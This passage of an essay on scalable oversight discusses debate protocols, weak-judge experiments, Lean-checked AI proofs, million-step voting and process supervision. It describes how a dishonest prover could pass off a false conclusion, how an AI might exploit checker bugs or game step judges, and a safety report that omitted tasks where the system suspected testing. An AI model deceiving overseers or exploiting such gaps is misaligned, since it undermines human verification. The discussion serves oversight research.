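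If the split passes, the opponent picks a subclaim at random, in proportion to the weights. If the prover has lied about the conclusion, the weights of its false answers add up to at least 1, so the opponent has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one. The opponent doesn't need to know which answers are false. In a tree with three levels and ρ = 4, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing the lie, and 300 debates would expose it about 99% of the time. With 99 papers at every split, the whole tree would have 970,299 leaves.

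In this protocol, honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every question separately. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it uses human judgment only by asking people for verdicts. The number of verdicts this protocol needs grows in proportion to ρᵈ. For three levels, that is roughly 64 verdicts when ρ is 4 and 125,000 when ρ is 50.

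### How far stability captures holism

For some problems, every way of splitting them into parts that the prover can answer efficiently may be unstable. A mathematical proof usually fails if any step fails. A claim that a large program has no back door is true only if every part of the program is clean. Even if the prover knows the right answer to such a question and to every subquestion, the protocol will reject its argument, because a dishonest prover could make one that looks the same. This mistake is safe, but it could keep people from using correct answers.

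A prover can sometimes make its case more stable by adding evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest running so many tests on a program that no single test matters much. This works for ordinary bugs, but a program with a back door triggered by one secret input could still pass them all. They hope that important problems will either be exact enough for a computer to check the proof or have enough overlapping evidence for a stable argument, but nobody has shown that this holds for all of them.

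Stability makes part of the holist's worry precise, because ρ measures how much a conclusion can depend on a few of its parts. A conclusion can depend on every part and still be stable, as the majority finding of 99 papers can be. Whether "risk" occurs an even number of times in a document also depends on every page, and two honest judges can answer that question by exchanging one bit. But if a dishonest system reports the counts for 300 pages, one false report can reverse the answer, so ρ is 300. A small interface therefore makes a task easy for honest judges to share, but does not make it safe to let a dishonest system report the parts.

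The theory doesn't address the relevance problem. It assumes that people judge each leaf correctly and that everyone agrees on a valid rule for combining the parts. In the safety report, every leaf passed, but no subclaim covered the excluded tasks. Barnes and Christiano let a debater challenge whether the claims, taken together, supported the answer. An opponent could use such a rule to bring in the footnote, but only after noticing that it mattered. Random checks also won't reveal a false assumption that all 99 papers and the judges share.

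### Experiments with debate

Most experiments have tested something simpler than a tree of claims. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker language models to judge stronger ones and compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer. They found that wrong answers convinced judges less often in debate when the models could choose which answer to defend. But *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out that most positive results on debate come from experiments that hide the reference material from the judge. Debaters who can quote a hidden text may help by supplying information, even if the judge gets no better at checking an argument.

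In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the judge see everything. One model solved a problem and defended its solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The table shows how much higher the judge's macro-F1 score was with debate than with consultancy. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The last two columns show how often, in a sample of its correct verdicts, the judge worked through the problem itself.

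| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain in points | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

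The last two differences in score could easily be due to chance, and the first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. In the three successful pairs, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals did not measurably help. Five pairs are too few for a general rule. Elasky and colleagues also did not train any model on the verdicts.

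In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how oversight changes as models improve. They rated models with Elo scores, as in chess. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, better models were better judges but not more successful debaters. On another set, performance in both roles changed little as models improved.

They then estimated how well a chain of oversight would work, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. They considered a total gap of 400 points, which in chess would give the stronger player an expected score of about 91%. For that gap, they estimated a 51.7% chance that every step succeeds with debate, and between 9.4% and 13.5% with three other oversight games. These estimates are extrapolations from fitted lines.

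Human judges benefited less. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. All could discuss the questions with the model, but half first read its arguments for both possible answers. These arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In another study, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in those answers, even when the answers were wrong.

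None of the experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested decomposition. Elasky and colleagues' judges read a complete solution and a critique, Engels and colleagues used a simple two-sided debate, and Recchia and colleagues' participants read arguments for two answers. Barnes and Christiano's physics debates did split arguments into claims and follow one branch, and obfuscation appeared in those debates. Elasky and colleagues say this problem doesn't directly apply to their protocol.

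To test prover-estimator debate, researchers would have to let the prover choose the split and show the judge only one leaf. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always faces an opponent that has adapted to it. Researchers could then use questions with known answers to measure how often a false conclusion is accepted, and how often the estimator successfully challenges a true one because the prover found only unstable arguments for it.

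## Tasks where step-by-step checking succeeds

There is one kind of argument in which a dishonest system can choose every part and still fail to get a false conclusion accepted. In a formal proof, each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic, and a computer checks them all. Formal proofs meet three conditions that together make local checks sufficient:

1. Someone has stated the whole task beforehand, so nothing outside the statement can change what counts as success.
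2. A judge can tell whether a step is right from the step itself and the few earlier results it names.
3. The rule for combining the steps preserves correctness, so the whole is right if every step is.

The safety report fails the first condition, because nobody had written down that the tests had to include tasks in which the system suspected it was being tested. The checker must also have enough time and resources to check every step. Barnes and Christiano's obfuscated arguments are impractical for people to check, mainly because they have too many steps, but a computer can check millions of steps.

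### How Lean checks a proof

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that people generally leave the checking to software. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs, and it is the most popular one among mathematicians, according to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026).

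*The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) introduces Lean with a theorem that 2 = 2. Lean displays the statement as a goal, and the writer has to supply steps until no goals are left. The writer can also type "sorry" in place of a proof to mark a gap to fill in later. This makes any goal disappear, so anyone relying on a finished proof has to make sure it contains no "sorry".

A slightly longer example is the proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. If the numbers are 2m and 2n, their sum is 2m + 2n, which equals 2(m + n) by the distributive law, and twice a whole number is even by definition. Lean can check the middle step just by comparing it with the distributive law, without any information about what the proof is for.

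Once Lean has accepted a theorem, later proofs can use it by name without rechecking its proof. They need only the theorem's statement, however long its proof was.

All of this relies on one small program, Lean's kernel, which checks every proof. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how AI models found a number of bugs in the kernel and similar programs during 2026. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of proving what it was asked to prove, though Breitner had not seen one do so without being told to. Lean's developers recommend running each proof through several independently written checkers, which are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also wrote a formally verified checker, which mathematicians used in November 2026 on an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

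### Two proofs that people accepted before understanding them

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well fast methods can approximate the best solution to a problem. In Max Cut, for example, the problem is to divide the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A standard method always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing a higher percentage is NP-hard, so most computer scientists would expect no fast method to do it.

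The proof came with a formal version that Lean could check one step at a time, but Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the next day that apparently no human had understood the proof yet. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She wanted a clear statement of what one component of the proof achieved, and an AI model had to assemble it from claims all over the paper.

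The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is about polyhedra, which are shapes with flat faces in any number of dimensions. You can walk from corner to corner along the edges. On a cube, no two corners are more than three edges apart. Hirsch asked whether the distance is always at most n − d, where n is the number of faces and d the number of dimensions. For the cube this is 6 − 3 = 3. Huiberts recounts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that Francisco Santos found a shape in 2010 that needed about 5% more than n − d. The polynomial version of the conjecture allowed much longer walks, up to some fixed polynomial in n and d, such as n²d.

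Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming*, had led an online project in 2010 that tried to settle this question. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI disproof. According to an AI model that Huiberts consulted, the smallest shape it constructs has

$$10^{10^{19}}$$

dimensions. No computer could ever list the corners of such a shape, but Lean can check a proof about it. Huiberts had not looked at the proof and believed the result because it came with a Lean version.

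### What the check leaves to people

Lean verifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to decide whether that statement means what they intended. If someone formalised the Hirsch conjecture with a definition of "edge" that accidentally left some edges out, corners would seem farther apart than they are. Lean might then accept a disproof that applies only to the misstated conjecture.

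Sometimes the formal statement is a different theorem from the paper's main result. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog run by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, examines OpenAI's October release of 722 papers, about 45% of which came with Lean code. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) shared on the social network Mastodon, Buzzard notes that for around 38 of 290 theorems, the code does not state the paper's main result. For example, one paper proves a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume that it did.

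Formal checking still makes a difference. By the time of Buzzard's post, OpenAI had retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the results, repeats OpenAI's warning that some results without a formal version "could have issues".

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that when AI systems translate written mathematics into Lean, the translation may prove the same theorem by a different argument. They argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Such a mismatch doesn't affect the theorem if the formal statement is right, but it leaves the written argument unchecked. They also show that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can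 solve. This rules out a method that works for every text, but an expert may still be able to check a particular statement.

As the holist can point out, this expert relies on background knowledge that isn't in the file. But the expert only has to judge the statement and the definitions it uses, which are usually much shorter than the proof. If a safety claim had a formal proof, a regulator's one reviewer could spend both days on the wording of the claim.

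Lean also doesn't give anyone an understanding of the result. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners argue that the real goal of mathematics is conceptual understanding, and that solving problems is only a proxy for it. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sign of new ideas, which mathematicians then discussed and simplified for years until students could learn them. When AI companies produce solutions quickly as a benchmark, that process may not happen.

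Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He points out that mathematicians' idea of understanding has changed before. For example, the proof classifying the finite simple groups is thousands of pages long, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Mathematicians may likewise have to interpret AI proofs as a community.

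A regulator may care less about understanding than a mathematician does, since a claim can be true even if nobody knows why. But someone also has to judge what a true claim implies, and the formal proof of the Hirsch result doesn't include that judgment. The result rules out a fast version of a well-known algorithm in its textbook form, but Huiberts could explain that it has little practical importance because the versions people use include tricks that the theorem doesn't cover.

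### A million moves without a mistake

Language models can also carry out very long tasks one step at a time without a formal proof. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, you move a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. You move one disc at a time and never put a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of D discs takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves. Leading models in 2025 could usually solve the puzzle with five or six discs in a single attempt, but almost always failed with more.

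Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They made a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, for each move. Each call contained the rules, a strategy, the position of the discs and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the new position, and both went into the next call.

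The usual strategy for an even number of discs has two rules. If the last move wasn't of the smallest disc, the model moves the smallest disc to the next peg in a fixed order. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disc in place. The model needs no other information about the past, so very little information has to pass from one move to the next.

For each move, the system collected replies until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a reply is right with probability p and all the wrong replies agree with each other, the right answer wins with probability

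$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}$$

Suppose one reply in 1,000 is wrong. If the system required a lead of two votes, it would complete all 1,048,575 moves correctly about 35% of the time. With a lead of three, it would do so 99.9% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and the system solved the puzzle without a mistake.

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps s, so the total cost grows in proportion to s ln s. A puzzle with 30 discs has 1,024 times as many moves but would need a lead of only four, so it would cost about 1,365 times as much. Giving each call more to do is far more expensive. If each reply had to contain 10,000 moves, most replies would include a mistake, and the formula implies that the puzzle would cost more than 10,000 times as much.

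Very long or wrongly formatted replies were more likely to repeat the same mistake, which voting can't correct, so the system discarded them and requested new ones. One move still took 18 rounds of voting.

The split was easy to find because people already knew how to solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight (working out a strategy) from execution (following it), and they tested only execution. They had early success letting models propose their own splits, but only for multiplying large numbers, which also has a well-known procedure. They leave open whether some important problems can't be split this way, or would take too much computation to find a split for.

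### Rewarding each step of the reasoning

Process supervision applies step-by-step checking to ordinary written reasoning. It would catch a student who simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes, whereas outcome supervision would reward the right answer.

For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), OpenAI researchers had people mark each step of many mathematical solutions, then trained a model to recognise good solutions by predicting those marks. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the improvement over outcome supervision at about 8% and notes that the marking took a lot of labour.

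Later work has made it cheaper to mark reasoning steps as right or wrong. *Dyve* (2025) uses AI systems to produce and filter the marks for its 117,000 training examples. It trains a model to check reasoning one step at a time, quickly when a step is easy and at length when it is hard, and to stop at the first error. Step-by-step checking works best in mathematics, where a step is usually either valid or invalid.

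Outside mathematics, it is often unclear whether a single action was correct. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) observes that researchers then have to estimate this from how the task turned out. The marks for the steps can therefore be no more reliable than the measure of the outcome. The paper also warns that a model trained to judge steps can be gamed, and proposes checking steps with fixed programs instead. Experts can also mark the steps, but this is expensive. In an example from *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), an assistant answers a regulatory question in 12 steps of legal reasoning. Process supervision needs a verdict on every step, instead of the single verdict needed for outcome supervision.

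Some recent systems check only the parts of a step that have a definite standard. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) describes a checker for questions about financial reports that, without access to the right answer, verifies the arithmetic and where each citation comes from. Applied to the safety report, a checker like this could confirm that three attempts in 30,000 tasks is one in 10,000 and that the numbers come from page 112, but it wouldn't check whether the developer had left any tasks out.

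*Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) uses a program to check whether plans for repairing a workflow follow declared rules, and limits its claims to what those rules express. Training on the cleaner plans that the program selected did not give a stable advantage across repeated experiments, so even a reliable check may not be enough to train a better model.

### The comparison with microworlds

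A holist could reply that all these successes come from microworlds. Early AI researchers used this word for small artificial domains, such as a table of toy blocks, in which the programmer had decided in advance everything that could matter. Programs often did well in microworlds but failed elsewhere. Dreyfus thought that adding more microworlds would never produce an understanding of the everyday world.

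The reply is fair for the Towers of Hanoi, where the position of 20 discs is all the relevant information and the model received the strategy in advance. It is much weaker for mathematics, where nobody had a procedure for proving the Unique Games Conjecture and the proof relies on a construction that surprised a specialist. Mathematicians often make progress through analogies between distant fields, which were Fodor's best example of isotropy. But isotropy affects the search for a proof, and once someone has found one, Lean can check it without any information about where the ideas came from.

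The holist has a stronger argument about specifying the task. Nobody knows how to write "this system does not try to sabotage its users' work" as a formal statement that covers every case people care about. Whether some act counts as sabotage depends on what the user wanted and what the system was trying to do.

Parts of the safety report could still meet the conditions for local checking. A regulator could require the testing software to record every task as it runs, and a program could then compare the total with the number in the developer's table. If the software had recorded 34,000 tasks and the table covered 30,000, the comparison would show that 4,000 were missing, without anyone having to read the footnote on page 231. The program couldn't tell whether leaving them out was justified, and someone would first have to think of requiring the comparison.
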